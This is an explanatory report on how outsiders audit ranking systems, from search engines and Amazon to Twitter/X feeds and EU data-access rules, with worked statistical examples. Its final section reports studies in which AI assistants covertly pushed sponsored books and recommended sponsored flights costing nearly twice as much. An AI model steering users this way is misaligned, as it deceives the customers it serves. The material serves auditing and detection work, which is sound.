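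Ethereum's auction may also become harder to study. Its next upgrade, Glamsterdam, will let builders show their bids only to the proposer. mike expects the auctions to stay open at first, but thinks builders who reveal their bids will be at a disadvantage. The upgrade is due on a test network on 15 December 2026 and has no main-network date yet, according to EconoTimes' *Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026). Private bids would remove one honest reason for builders to move together, but outside auditors would lose much of the data they need to measure how closely builders do so.

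## Search-engine audits that compare paired queries

Outside auditors who suspect bias in a search engine's rankings have to collect pages of results and compare them, because the engine shows each page to one user and keeps its ranking formula secret. They have never had a public record like Ethereum's bids.

Some researchers write scripts that search from invented accounts, which lets them change one thing at a time. Others crawl the engine, often from many places. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2019) searched Google daily for every candidate in the 2018 US federal elections and collected over 4 million web addresses in six months. A crawl shows how results change over time but not what any real person saw, so researchers also recruit volunteers to install a browser extension that copies their results pages.

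### Two identical accounts and a third

Two people who search for the same words at the same moment can get different results even if the engine has no data on either of them. Data centres hold slightly different copies of the index, and companies test new rankings on some users. Earlier searches can also affect the results. Someone who searched Google for "hawaii" and then for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, got results about Urban Outfitters in Hawaii.

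*Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017), which extends their 2013 paper, measured this noise by adding a control account to every experiment. To test whether Google treats men and women differently, for example, the researchers created a male account and two identical female ones. Any difference between the two female accounts must be noise, so a difference between the male and female accounts counts as personalisation only if it is larger. All the accounts searched at the same moment, from neighbouring internet addresses and through the same Google address. The researchers waited 11 minutes between searches because an earlier search stopped affecting results after about ten.

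Each account ran 120 queries a day for 30 days. Google's results changed measurably only with the user's login status and the location the search came from. Gender, age, browser and search history made no visible difference. Some accounts ran 24 news searches a day and always clicked on the same news site, but after a month Google ranked that site no higher for them.

The researchers also recruited 200 real Google users and routed their searches through a server, which ran each search at the same time from two fresh accounts. On average, a result was 11.7 percentage points more likely to differ between a user and a fresh account than between the two fresh accounts. Location accounted for most of this difference. The searches were run in 2012 and 2013, so the findings are more outdated than the method.

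### Scoring two pages of results

The simplest way to compare two pages is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of results they share by the number of distinct results on either page. It ignores order. Kendall's tau measures order by taking every possible pair of results and checking whether both pages put the same one higher:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order)/all pairs

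Suppose one account sees the results A, B, C, D, E and another sees B, A, C, E, D. Five results make ten pairs. Two pairs, A and B and D and E, appear in opposite orders on the two pages, and the other eight appear in the same order, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Identical pages score 1. Tau gives both swaps equal weight, although far more people click on the first result than on the fifth.

In the Google study, the results from two identical browser set-ups had an average Jaccard index of 0.998 but an average tau of only 0.88. A page of ten results contains 45 pairs, so a tau of 0.88 means about 2.7 pairs were in the opposite order. Nearly all the noise was therefore in the order of the results, which is also what a small nudge would change.

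Hannák and colleagues also compared pages position by position, which gives a yes-or-no outcome for each result. Suppose identical accounts differ on 10% of results, and an account with some trait differs on 12%. With a two-sided 5% test and 80% power, the formula for two proportions gives

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88)/0.02² ≈ 3,800 results in each arm

If the results are independent, each arm needs about 3,800 of them, or 380 pages of ten. Results on the same page usually aren't independent, because a new result near the top pushes everything below it down. If their correlation is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and each arm needs about 10,700 results. Running the same query again the next day helps less than adding a new one, since most of the results will be the same.

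Detecting an increase as large as the 11.7 points measured for real users would take only about 150 independent results. But if the engine swapped two neighbouring results on one page in a hundred, the share of differing results would rise from 10% to 10.2%, and detecting that would take about 356,000 results in each arm.

### A tilt that every account sees

If Google ranked favourable pages about one candidate higher for everybody, the results for the two identical accounts and the third account would all have the same tilt, and the audit would not detect it. Detecting it requires a baseline from outside the suspected system, as does detecting a constant nudge to prices.

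For *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (2018), Robertson, Jiang and colleagues recruited 187 people after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 and collected their results pages through a browser extension. They then gave each website a partisan score based on how often registered Republicans and registered Democrats shared links to it on Twitter.

*Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, a companion study of the same 187 people, also used a paired design. It ran 105 queries in an ordinary browser window and a private one at the same time, with each person's private window as the comparison.

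Robertson and colleagues found little evidence of a "filter bubble", in which people mostly see results that suit their existing views. But they found that results near the bottom of the page leaned further left than those near the top, so giving higher-ranked results more weight shifted the average page's lean to the right.

The unweighted average is a useful baseline because it uses the same results but ignores their order. Suppose three results score +0.3, 0 and −0.3, in that order, where a positive score means that Republicans share the site more. Their unweighted average is zero. Weights of 3, 2 and 1 for first, second and third place raise the average to +0.1, and this difference is due entirely to the order.

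But an honest ranking can have an average score other than zero. Someone who searches for a Republican senator probably wants the senator's own website, which Republicans are more likely to share, so a good search engine would put it first. The score also reflects who shares a website as a whole, so a neutral report gets the same score as a slanted page on the same site.

Using people's clicks as the baseline would create a different problem, because Google's results would then count as too moderate. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022) tracked panelists' browsing during the 2018 and 2020 US election campaigns and found that people chose more partisan and unreliable news than Google showed them.

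### Amazon's ranking of its own products

On a shopping site, the auditor knows who would benefit from biased rankings. Amazon controls its search results and sells its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, alongside other companies' products. In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) used a browser panel to collect the results shoppers saw. They found that Amazon's brands ranked higher than observably similar products. The extra prominence was 30% to 60% of what sponsored products receive.

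Products that are "observably similar" to a researcher may differ in ways that Amazon can see. The researcher can see price, star rating and number of reviews, but Amazon may also know how often customers return a product. Suppose Amazon's own products have a return rate two percentage points lower than their rivals', and an unbiased ranking moves a product up five places for each point its return rate falls. Amazon's products would then rank ten places higher than seemingly identical ones without any favouritism. For this reason, Waldfogel (2024) warns that regressing rank on product characteristics may not be convincing evidence of bias.

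*Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, also by Waldfogel, used over 8 million search results from 22 of Amazon's national sites. With basic product characteristics held equal, Amazon's own products ranked 24 positions better on average. This advantage was large compared with those of 142 other popular brands, which presumably also have good qualities that a researcher can't see.

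The timing of a later drop in Amazon's advantage is more persuasive. In September 2023 the European Union designated Amazon a "gatekeeper", which bans it from self-preferencing. Soon afterwards, Amazon's advantage fell from about 30 positions to about 20, while other major brands' positions did not change. Product quality is unlikely to have fallen that quickly, so Amazon could probably remove roughly ten of the 30 positions itself. The comparison can't show how much of the remaining 20 reflects quality.

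Another approach compares the sales of products in the same position. If Amazon's products sell worse than rivals', Amazon has probably ranked them higher than shoppers' demand justifies. The auditor needs sales data and a good estimate of how much position itself affects sales, but not a list of every characteristic that matters. The result also depends on how favouritism is defined. Researchers who measured products' overall visibility on three Amazon marketplaces, instead of their position in particular searches, found almost no self-preferencing.

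### Search answers written by AI

Google now often places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above its ordinary results. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, tested 11,500 queries and found AI Overviews on 51.5% of the queries that best represented real searches. They compared pages using rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to agreement near the top. When they ran the same search twice at the same time, the ordinary results scored 0.86 and the sources cited by the AI Overviews scored 0.69. Small changes in wording, such as "what's" for "what is", reduced these scores to 0.74 and 0.49. Audits of AI Overviews therefore start with considerably more noise than audits of ordinary results.

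The two kinds of search also draw on different sources. On average, 18% of the pages that appeared in either the ordinary results or the AI Overview appeared in both. This is not evidence of a tilt, because ordinary results from Google and Bing overlapped less (0.14) than Google's ordinary results and its AI Overviews did (0.23).

Grossman and colleagues also found that AI Overviews cited Google's own sites, including YouTube, more often than ordinary search did. This looks like self-preference, but the comparison has the same weakness as the Amazon regressions, because a video may be easier to use in a summary than a page full of menus and advertisements. The ordinary ranking is also a doubtful baseline, because Google controls it too.

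Auditors disagree on whether Google's AI Overviews cite better or worse sources than ordinary search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries over 40 days. The websites that AI Overviews cited were more credible than those on the first page of ordinary results, although nearly 30% of the cited websites did not appear on that page. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews were less likely than ordinary search to cite government and educational sites. For questions about politicians, 11.4% of the rated sources in AI Overviews had questionable credibility, against 10.6% in ordinary search. The studies used different queries and measures of quality, so both could be right.

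An auditor can avoid choosing a baseline by looking for contradictions within a page. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care. When a page showed both an AI Overview and a featured snippet (a passage that Google lifts from a website), the two were inconsistent in 33% of cases. The inconsistency shows a quality problem, but it doesn't show which of the two was wrong or whether the errors favoured anyone.

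*Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) reports the largest measurement of noise in AI answers. The study asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 200 questions that call for a list, each 50 times for Germany and 50 times for the United States. Two answers to the same question from the same system named different first items 32% of the time. Detecting a rise from 32% to 34% would take about 8,700 independent comparisons in each arm, with two answers per comparison. For ordinary results pages, 380 pairs could be enough to detect the earlier rise from 10% to 12%, because each page supplies ten results.

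Even finding a system's usual first choice can be hard. When the two most common first items were within ten percentage points of each other, a sample of eight answers identified the more common one only about half the time, and a sample of 25 about 60% of the time. A company that checks a few answers before and after a suspected change could easily mistake random variation for steering.

Differences between systems were larger. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini always listed Kambala, a buffalo race, first, while Perplexity never listed it. Repeating the question makes it more certain that the systems differ, but does not show which answer an unbiased system would give.

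### How much the order can change people's minds

The harm from a biased ranking depends on how strongly the order of results influences people. Epstein and Robertson called this influence the search engine manipulation effect and reported five experiments on it in a 2015 paper, which Epstein (2023) reprinted in testimony to the US Senate.

Each of the first three experiments had 102 participants in San Diego. They read short biographies of the two main candidates in Australia's 2010 election, Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, and said how they would vote. They then spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine with 30 real results. Everyone could open the same pages, but one group saw pages favouring Gillard first, another saw pages favouring Abbott first, and a control group saw a balanced order. Afterwards, participants again said how they would vote.

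The second and third experiments disguised the bias by moving one result that favoured the other candidate onto the first page. The fourth repeated the third online with people from all 50 US states. The fifth, which had three candidates and no neutral group, recruited undecided voters during India's 2014 election.

| Experiment | Participants | Increase in votes for the favoured candidate | Participants in biased groups who showed no awareness of the bias |
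|---|---|---|---|
| 1. San Diego, undisguised | 102 | 48.4% | 75% |
| 2. San Diego, opposing result in fourth place | 102 | 63.3% | 85% |
| 3. San Diego, opposing result in third place | 102 | 36.7% | 100% |
| 4. United States, online | 2,100 | 37.1% | 91.4% |
| 5. India | 2,150 | 10.6% | 99.5% |

These percentages are easy to misread because they combine the effects of favouring each candidate. In the first experiment, votes for Gillard rose from 8 to 22 in the group shown results favouring her, and votes for Abbott rose from 23 to 24 in the group shown results favouring him. The combined total rose from 31 to 46, or 48.4%. Zweig objects to this addition in *Watching the watchers* because a real search engine could favour only one candidate at a time.

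The fourth experiment is large enough to separate the two. Gillard gained 24.6 percentage points in the group whose results favored her, and Abbott gained 12.6 in the group whose results favored him. But the control group also moved 6.3 points toward Gillard, so the biased order added about 18 points for her and 19 for him. This means the order changed the votes of around 18 or 19 people in a hundred. The published 37.1% is a fair estimate of the change in the winning margin, which is about twice that share because each person who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other.

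Even that interpretation fails with three candidates. Zweig calculates that the favoured candidate in India gained 2% to 4% of all participants, depending on who was favoured. Epstein and Robertson write in their summary that biased rankings can shift undecided voters by "20% or more". For India, the figure came close to 20% only after they removed the 56 people who had moved against the bias, which was bound to make the effect look larger. The often-quoted 80% applies to moderate Republicans in the fourth experiment, one of many subgroups the researchers examined.

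*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all* (Epstein and Li, 2024) is a later replication that used the same method on topics other than elections. In data from 2016, the number of people choosing the favoured view rose by 25.0% for artificial intelligence, 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for whether people are born gay. The increase for artificial intelligence was 31 people out of 246, or 12.6 percentage points. The study excluded people with strong opinions. It also came from Epstein's own institute, so it is weaker support than an independent replication.

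Epstein and Robertson estimate the largest winning margin that a search engine could overturn by multiplying the share of voters who are online, the share of those who are undecided, and the measured effect. If 80% of voters are online and 10% of them are undecided, an effect of 37.1% gives a margin of about 3 points. That could decide a close election, but the estimate assumes that every undecided voter online searches for the candidates and responds as the participants did. Participants in the fourth experiment barely knew the candidates and had no campaign going on around them. The much smaller effect in India is probably a better guide to a real election.

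None of these experiments tested a small nudge, such as moving one article up by one place. In the biased groups, almost every result on the first page favoured the same candidate. Small changes near the top could still matter. Epstein and Robertson cite an analysis of about 300 million clicks in which 32.5% went to the first result and 17.6% to the second. But a click is much easier to change than a vote, and the effect on votes may not shrink in proportion to the size of the reordering.

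### Steering that only some people see

A search engine could also show a biased order only to the people most likely to be influenced by it. Epstein and Robertson point out that a company able to customise rankings could avoid showing the biased order to voters who would react against it. If 1% of users saw the biased order, a random panel of 187 people would have a 15% chance of including none of them, and would most likely include only one or two. This calculation is for a random panel, but volunteers who install a browser extension for researchers are not a random sample.

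Scripted accounts can copy some traits of the likely targets, but the auditor has to guess which traits matter. Epstein and Li argue for permanent monitoring because search pages disappear after the user sees them and can't be reconstructed after an election. A large archive would help investigators find out which users saw which results, but they would still disagree about how those results should have been ordered. Outsiders also can't withhold a ranking change from a random group of users, as the company could.

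## Social feeds tested against a group left without the algorithm

When Twitter began using machine learning to rank home feeds in 2016, it left out a random 1% of accounts. These users kept the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Because this holdout group was random, it provides the baseline that outside auditors of search engines have to estimate.

*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared the holdout group with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked feed. Most of the researchers worked at Twitter. By mid-2020 the experiment covered about 9.3 million daily users, nearly 2 million of them in the holdout group.

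### How far ranking carried each party's tweets

Twitter counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. A party's reach on a given day is the number of people who saw at least one of its tweets. If R is its reach in the ranked group and H its reach in the holdout group,

amplification = [(R + 1)/(4H + 4) − 1] × 100%

The factor of 4 corrects for the ranked group being four times as large as the holdout group, and the added 1 and 4 prevent division by zero. If 1,000 people in the holdout group and 8,000 in the ranked group see a party's tweets, amplification is about 100%, which means ranking doubled the party's reach.

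The researchers applied this to 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries, from April to mid-August 2020. Ranking increased every party's reach, in some cases by more than 200%. In six of the seven countries, it amplified the main right-wing party significantly more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada (167% for the Conservatives, 43% for the Liberals) and was also large in the United Kingdom (176% for the Conservatives, 112% for Labour). In Germany the difference was not significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

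Every party gained, which isn't surprising. The formula divides by the number of accounts in each group, not by time spent on Twitter, so if ranking makes people scroll more, almost everyone's reach rises. The ranked feed also adds tweets from accounts the user doesn't follow. Comparing two parties removes any effect that raises both equally.

Researchers who use random assignment still have to judge what to count. Huszár and colleagues used two published ratings of media bias for American news. Ranking amplified the partisan right slightly more than the partisan left according to one rating, while the partisan left gained noticeably less than every other category according to the other.

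### When a party gains more than its members

The difference between parties was no longer statistically significant when the researchers measured each politician separately. Some politicians gained up to 400% in reach and others lost reach.

Both results can be true because politicians share audiences. Suppose two parties each have two politicians, and ranking raises each politician's reach from 100 people to 200.

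| | People who see both politicians, chronological | Party's reach, chronological | People who see both, ranked | Party's reach, ranked | Party's amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 0 | 200 | 100 | 300 | 50% |
| Party B | 50 | 150 | 50 | 350 | 133% |

All four politicians have an amplification of 100%, but party B gains far more than party A because the algorithm mostly shows party B's tweets to new people. It often shows party A's second politician to people who already see the first. A regulator concerned with how many voters a party reaches should use the party figure, and a politician complaining of unfair treatment should use the individual one. In both measures, someone who sees twenty of a party's tweets in a day counts the same as someone who sees one.

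The individual result is also weaker evidence of equal treatment than it may seem. If amplification within a party has a standard deviation of 100 percentage points, a comparison of 200 politicians with 200 others has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is about 28 points or more.

### Small tilts and blind spots

A holdout group can reveal a tilt that an audit with paired accounts would miss. Members of the holdout group don't get the algorithm's ranking, so a tilt present in every ranked feed appears as a difference between them and other users.

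The groups were also large enough to detect small differences. The holdout group had 1.86 million people, and the ranked group had four times as many. If 10% of users see a party's tweets on a given day, a two-sided 5% test on that day's data has 80% power to detect a 0.7% increase in the party's reach. Detecting a 0.1% increase would take nearly 50 times as much data. This precision applies to how the algorithm treated particular tweets on a particular day. It is harder to establish whether the algorithm favours a party in general, because the results vary between politicians and between days.

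A holdout group is more likely than a small panel to reveal steering aimed at a few people. If Twitter had tilted the feeds of the 1% of users with a particular trait, about 19,000 people in the holdout group would have had that trait. An analyst who knew the trait could detect, within a day, a 7% increase in reach among these users. Averaged over all users, the increase would be only 0.07%, which is far too small for an analyst who didn't know the trait to detect.

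The comparison can't detect a tilt that affects both groups. Holdout users were also subject to Twitter's post removals, search results, trending topics and suggestions of whom to follow. If Twitter had hidden a party's tweets from a tenth of the people in each group who would otherwise have seen them, the party's reach would have fallen by 10% in both groups and its amplification would have stayed the same.

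A holdout group is also of limited use when the steering comes from accounts. If a thousand AI agents post more often in favour of a candidate, both groups see more of those posts, and amplification may not change. If the agents "like" the candidate's posts instead, the ranking may promote those posts, and the test would detect amplification even though nobody at the company had changed anything.

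Spillovers are another difficulty, because people in the holdout group see what users with ranked feeds retweet. Suppose ranking doubles a party's reach in the ranked group, and the resulting retweets raise its reach in the holdout group by 20%. Measured amplification is then 2/1.2 − 1, or 67%, instead of 100%. Huszár and colleagues therefore think their figures are probably too low. Spillovers could also widen or narrow the measured gap between parties, because they lower a party's figure more if its supporters retweet more.

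The most important limitation for detecting steering is that comparison with a chronological feed measures the effect of the whole algorithm, not just of any deliberate boost. Twitter's system ranked tweets partly by how likely each user was to like, retweet or reply to them. If Conservative politicians in Canada wrote tweets that drew more reactions, a system designed without any political goal would have amplified them more. Huszár and colleagues did not establish the cause. To test for a deliberate boost, Twitter would need a holdout group that gets the same ranking with only the suspected boost removed.

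### A jump in engagement in July 2024

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in 2022. Shortly before the 2024 US presidential election, Graham and Andrejevic, two researchers in Australia, released a preprint that used public engagement counts to look for signs of a change in the platform's algorithm. They had no holdout group. They studied more than 56,000 posts, according to The Independent. They compared views, retweets and likes for Musk's account with those for other prominent accounts, then compared Republican-leaning with Democrat-leaning accounts.

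A structural-break test pointed to a change in engagement with Musk's posts around 13 July 2024. According to Graham, views of his posts then rose by 138%, retweets by 238% and likes by 186%, far more than for the other accounts. Researchers used the same method to date German petrol stations' adoption of pricing software.

That was also the day a gunman shot at Donald Trump and Musk endorsed him. Interest in politics surged, and Musk became much more important to the campaign. People might have sought out his posts for that reason, and he might have started posting about subjects that drew more reactions. A system that ranks by expected engagement would then show his posts to more people, even if nobody changed its code. Comparing Musk with other accounts controls for a general rise in political interest, but not for a rise in interest in Musk.

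If the three percentages describe the same posts, retweets per view rose by about 42% and likes per view by about 20%. If X had simply shown Musk's posts to more people, these rates would probably have stayed level or fallen, because the additional viewers would tend to be less interested. The increases fit a more enthusiastic audience better than wider exposure alone, although X could have chosen the additional viewers for their enthusiasm.

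Musk's account also had an unusual advantage well before July 2024. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) collected each participant's ranked and chronological timelines and counted how many more posts by each author appeared in the ranked one. Musk's account had the largest increase by a wide margin.

The break is therefore good evidence that something changed in mid-July, but weak evidence that X changed its algorithm. Graham and Andrejevic say only that the pattern may indicate an algorithmic shift. A holdout group with chronological feeds would have helped, because Musk's posts would have spread further in those feeds only if he posted more, gained followers or got more retweets. A larger increase in ranked feeds would point to the ranking, but it could still be the ranking's normal response to more engagement. Distinguishing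 that from a changed algorithm would require the code and a record of changes to it.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

In 2023 X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, which made a randomised experiment possible without the company's help. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. Of the original participants, 76% already used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the experiment tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

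The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Positive values for the political attitudes mean a shift in a conservative or pro-Kremlin direction.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
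| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| All attitudes to policy and current news | 0.12 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

People who switched to the ranked feed were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the investigations into Trump unacceptable than those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

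The 95% confidence interval for the combined measure of attitudes runs from 0.04 to 0.21. With an interval that wide, the experiment had 80% power only for effects of about 0.12 or more, and would often have missed somewhat smaller ones. The estimate may also be too high, because significant results from small samples tend to overstate the effect.

Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. From the chronological feeds to the ranked ones, the share of conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1%, the share of liberal posts rose from 32.0% to 33.0%, and the share from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. Either the extra conservative posts or the loss of news could have changed people's views, and the experiment can't separate their effects because participants got both changes together.

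Switching the algorithm off didn't undo its effect, which is the most useful result for auditors. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched it on began following more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched. Turning off an algorithm that has run for years therefore gives a contaminated baseline. Twitter's original holdout group avoided much of this problem because its members had never had a ranked feed.

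The same problem affects studies that compare one person's two timelines. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King’s Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues reused the timelines that had revealed Musk's advantage and again found that right-leaning accounts reached wider audiences in ranked feeds. If the ranking had already led users to follow some of those accounts, their posts also appear in the baseline, so the comparison understates the effect.

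The difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off may also reflect differences between the people who started on each feed. The experiment randomly selected who switched, but participants had chosen their original feeds themselves. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits didn't remove the difference, though Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose a chronological feed may differ in ways they didn't measure.

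### Who can run these tests

A platform can create a holdout group whenever it changes its ranking. Outsiders can pay people to change a setting, if the platform offers one, or to install a browser extension that reorders their feeds, as researchers did on X in a 2025 experiment. These experiments are much smaller, so they can only detect larger effects. By the earlier calculation, an experiment with 5,000 users split evenly has an 80% chance of detecting a 24% increase in a party's daily reach, while Twitter's own groups give the same chance of detecting a 0.7% increase.

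Outsiders have also lost access to some data. X ended free access to its research interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

The European Union's Digital Services Act is meant to give researchers another route. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT, as a search engine, to those covered by these rules, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). Article 40 of the act has separate provisions for public data, which researchers request directly from the platform, and non-public data, which might include records from a holdout group.

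A national regulator has to approve researchers before they can get non-public data. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, handles most of these applications because most of the large platforms have their European base there. Applicants must work at an academic institution, have no commercial interest in the research, study a systemic risk to the EU, and show that they can protect the data. A study of several platforms needs a separate application for each one.

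The process has been open since October 2025. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe the rejection of their own application in *If at first you don’t succeed*, so at least one had failed by then.

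Access to public data depends heavily on the platform. X rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three-quarters, according to conference notes on Snurblog. The Commission has fined X in its first non-compliance decision under the Act, and says that decision enforced the duty to provide public data.

Researchers and platforms also disagree about what data researchers are entitled to. The Act never defines "data", and Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms use this gap to offer only predefined sets of aggregated, anonymised data. Total views per post would not be enough to repeat the Twitter study, which required knowing each user's group and which tweets that user saw. Researchers have asked for the results of platforms' internal experiments, which could include holdout groups. But Article 40 gives access only to data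 a platform already holds, so it can't help if the platform never kept a holdout group.

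## AI assistants that favour a sponsor or their own maker

Researchers can test a shopping assistant without waiting for a platform to share its experiments. They can build an assistant on a commercial language model, randomly choose which products it should promote, and see what people buy. The setting is artificial, but the random selection provides an unbiased baseline.

An assistant can favour a product because its operator told it to, because its training or software makes it do so by default, or because of the content it reads.

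### Sponsors chosen by lottery

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers each choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to an assistant running one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A random fifth of the titles were sponsored, which most participants did not know.

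| How the sponsored titles were promoted | Participants who chose one | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored titles at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored titles first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

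Accuracy is the share of the titles a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. When the assistant was openly persuasive, only 22.3% of participants noticed any bias, though those who did usually named the sponsored books. When it was told to hide its intent, 14.6% noticed.

The lottery makes these figures easy to interpret. Even if a reader only wants the best-reviewed thriller, that book has a one-in-five chance of being sponsored, because the lottery didn't depend on quality. Without steering, readers would therefore choose sponsored books about 20% of the time, whatever their preferences. Hidden differences in quality, which were a problem in the Amazon case, don't affect this baseline.

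A known baseline also makes the test more sensitive. An assistant that merely listed sponsored titles first had a rate of 26.8%, which was significantly above 20% but not significantly above the search page's 22.4%, because the 22.4% has its own sampling error. The search page's rate was not significantly above 20%. But with 402 participants, the test had 80% power only for an effect of about 5.6 points, so placement on the search page may have had a smaller effect that the test missed.

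An auditor with the list of sponsored titles could easily detect steering this strong. It would take only about a dozen choices to distinguish 61.2% from 20%, and about 40 to detect steering by the assistant that hid its intent. A customer couldn't run this test, because they see only one conversation and don't have the list.

Openly persuasive assistants wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and those that hid their intent wrote 29 more. When the assistant had no instruction to persuade, its descriptions of sponsored and unsponsored books hardly differed. Persuasion seemed to work mainly by making the alternatives look worse. Caveats about unsponsored books and flat descriptions of them were better predictors of someone choosing a sponsored book than praise was. Salvi and colleagues did not randomise the wording, so this correlation may not be causal.

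### A rise of one percentage point

These effects are far larger than the nudges in the rest of this subject. Suppose that an assistant were only slightly more promotional than the search page, and raised the share of sponsored choices from 22.4% to 23.4%. With a two-sided 5% test and 80% power, detecting this takes

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.224 × 0.776 + 0.234 × 0.766)/0.01² ≈ 28,000 choices in each arm

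This is about 70 times as many participants as Salvi and colleagues had in each arm of their study, which they sized to detect an effect of roughly ten points. A one-point tilt changes one choice in a hundred, so no customer could notice it.

The lottery lets the auditor compare sponsored choices with the known 20% instead of with a second group of people. Detecting a rise to 21% then takes about 12,700 choices in total, while a two-group experiment would need about 25,600 in each group.

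Favouritism towards a single sponsor is harder to detect than favouritism towards a fifth of the catalogue. The rise from 22.4% to 23.4% is a relative increase of about 4.5%. Detecting the same relative increase for a product that normally gets 1% of choices would take nearly 800,000 choices in each arm.

Even the easier experiment, with its 56,000 choices, would cost outsiders more than $110,000 before bonuses at the $2 that Salvi and colleagues paid each participant. An operator could collect the choices from live conversations almost for free. According to PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hold 84%*, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT in March 2026. If one in a thousand of them made one product choice a week with its help, OpenAI would have 56,000 choices in under half a day.

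To use them, the operator would have to randomise sponsorship, for example by switching it off in a random share of conversations, as Twitter switched off ranking for its holdout group, or by rotating it at random among products that had paid for it. Outsiders can't do either on a commercial assistant. They can give the same model their own instructions to promote something and see how it responds, but that doesn't reveal what the operator has told it.

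### Flights at nearly twice the price

The question has become more practical since January 2026, when OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, examined what models do when a sponsor's interests conflict with the customer's. They gave 23 models the role of a booking assistant and a choice of two flights, of which the sponsored one cost almost twice as much. The operator's instructions encouraged the model to favour sponsored airlines but did not require it to.

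Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The researchers chose the sponsored airlines at random in every trial, so a preference for particular airlines can't explain this. An assistant working only for the traveller should almost never choose the more expensive of two otherwise equal flights, so the baseline rate is near zero.

The figures for individual models are less certain than the overall count. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight 83% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. For Gemini 3 Pro with less well-off travellers, the paper's introduction gives a rate of 27%, but its results give 0%.

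On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of well-off travellers and 48.6% of less well-off ones. An auditor who posed as only one kind of customer would therefore get the wrong overall rate. The error would be large for some models, such as DeepSeek-R1, whose rates for the two groups differed by 62 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues also ran what amounts to an interest test, like the one that economists used on the Libor banks. They varied the operator's commission and the traveller's wealth, then fitted

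log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper fare − dearer fare)/wealth + γ × commission

where γ measures whether the recommendation responds to what the operator stands to earn. Most models responded to the traveller's finances, but γ was inconsistent, and for several models it was zero or negative. The models seem to have followed the instruction to favour a sponsor without paying much attention to how much money was involved. Those that already recommended the sponsor nearly every time also had little room to respond to a higher commission.

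An auditor who checked only whether recommendations rise with commission could therefore clear a model that almost always favours the sponsor. Comparing the model's choices with and without the sponsorship instruction would reveal the overall shift toward the sponsor.

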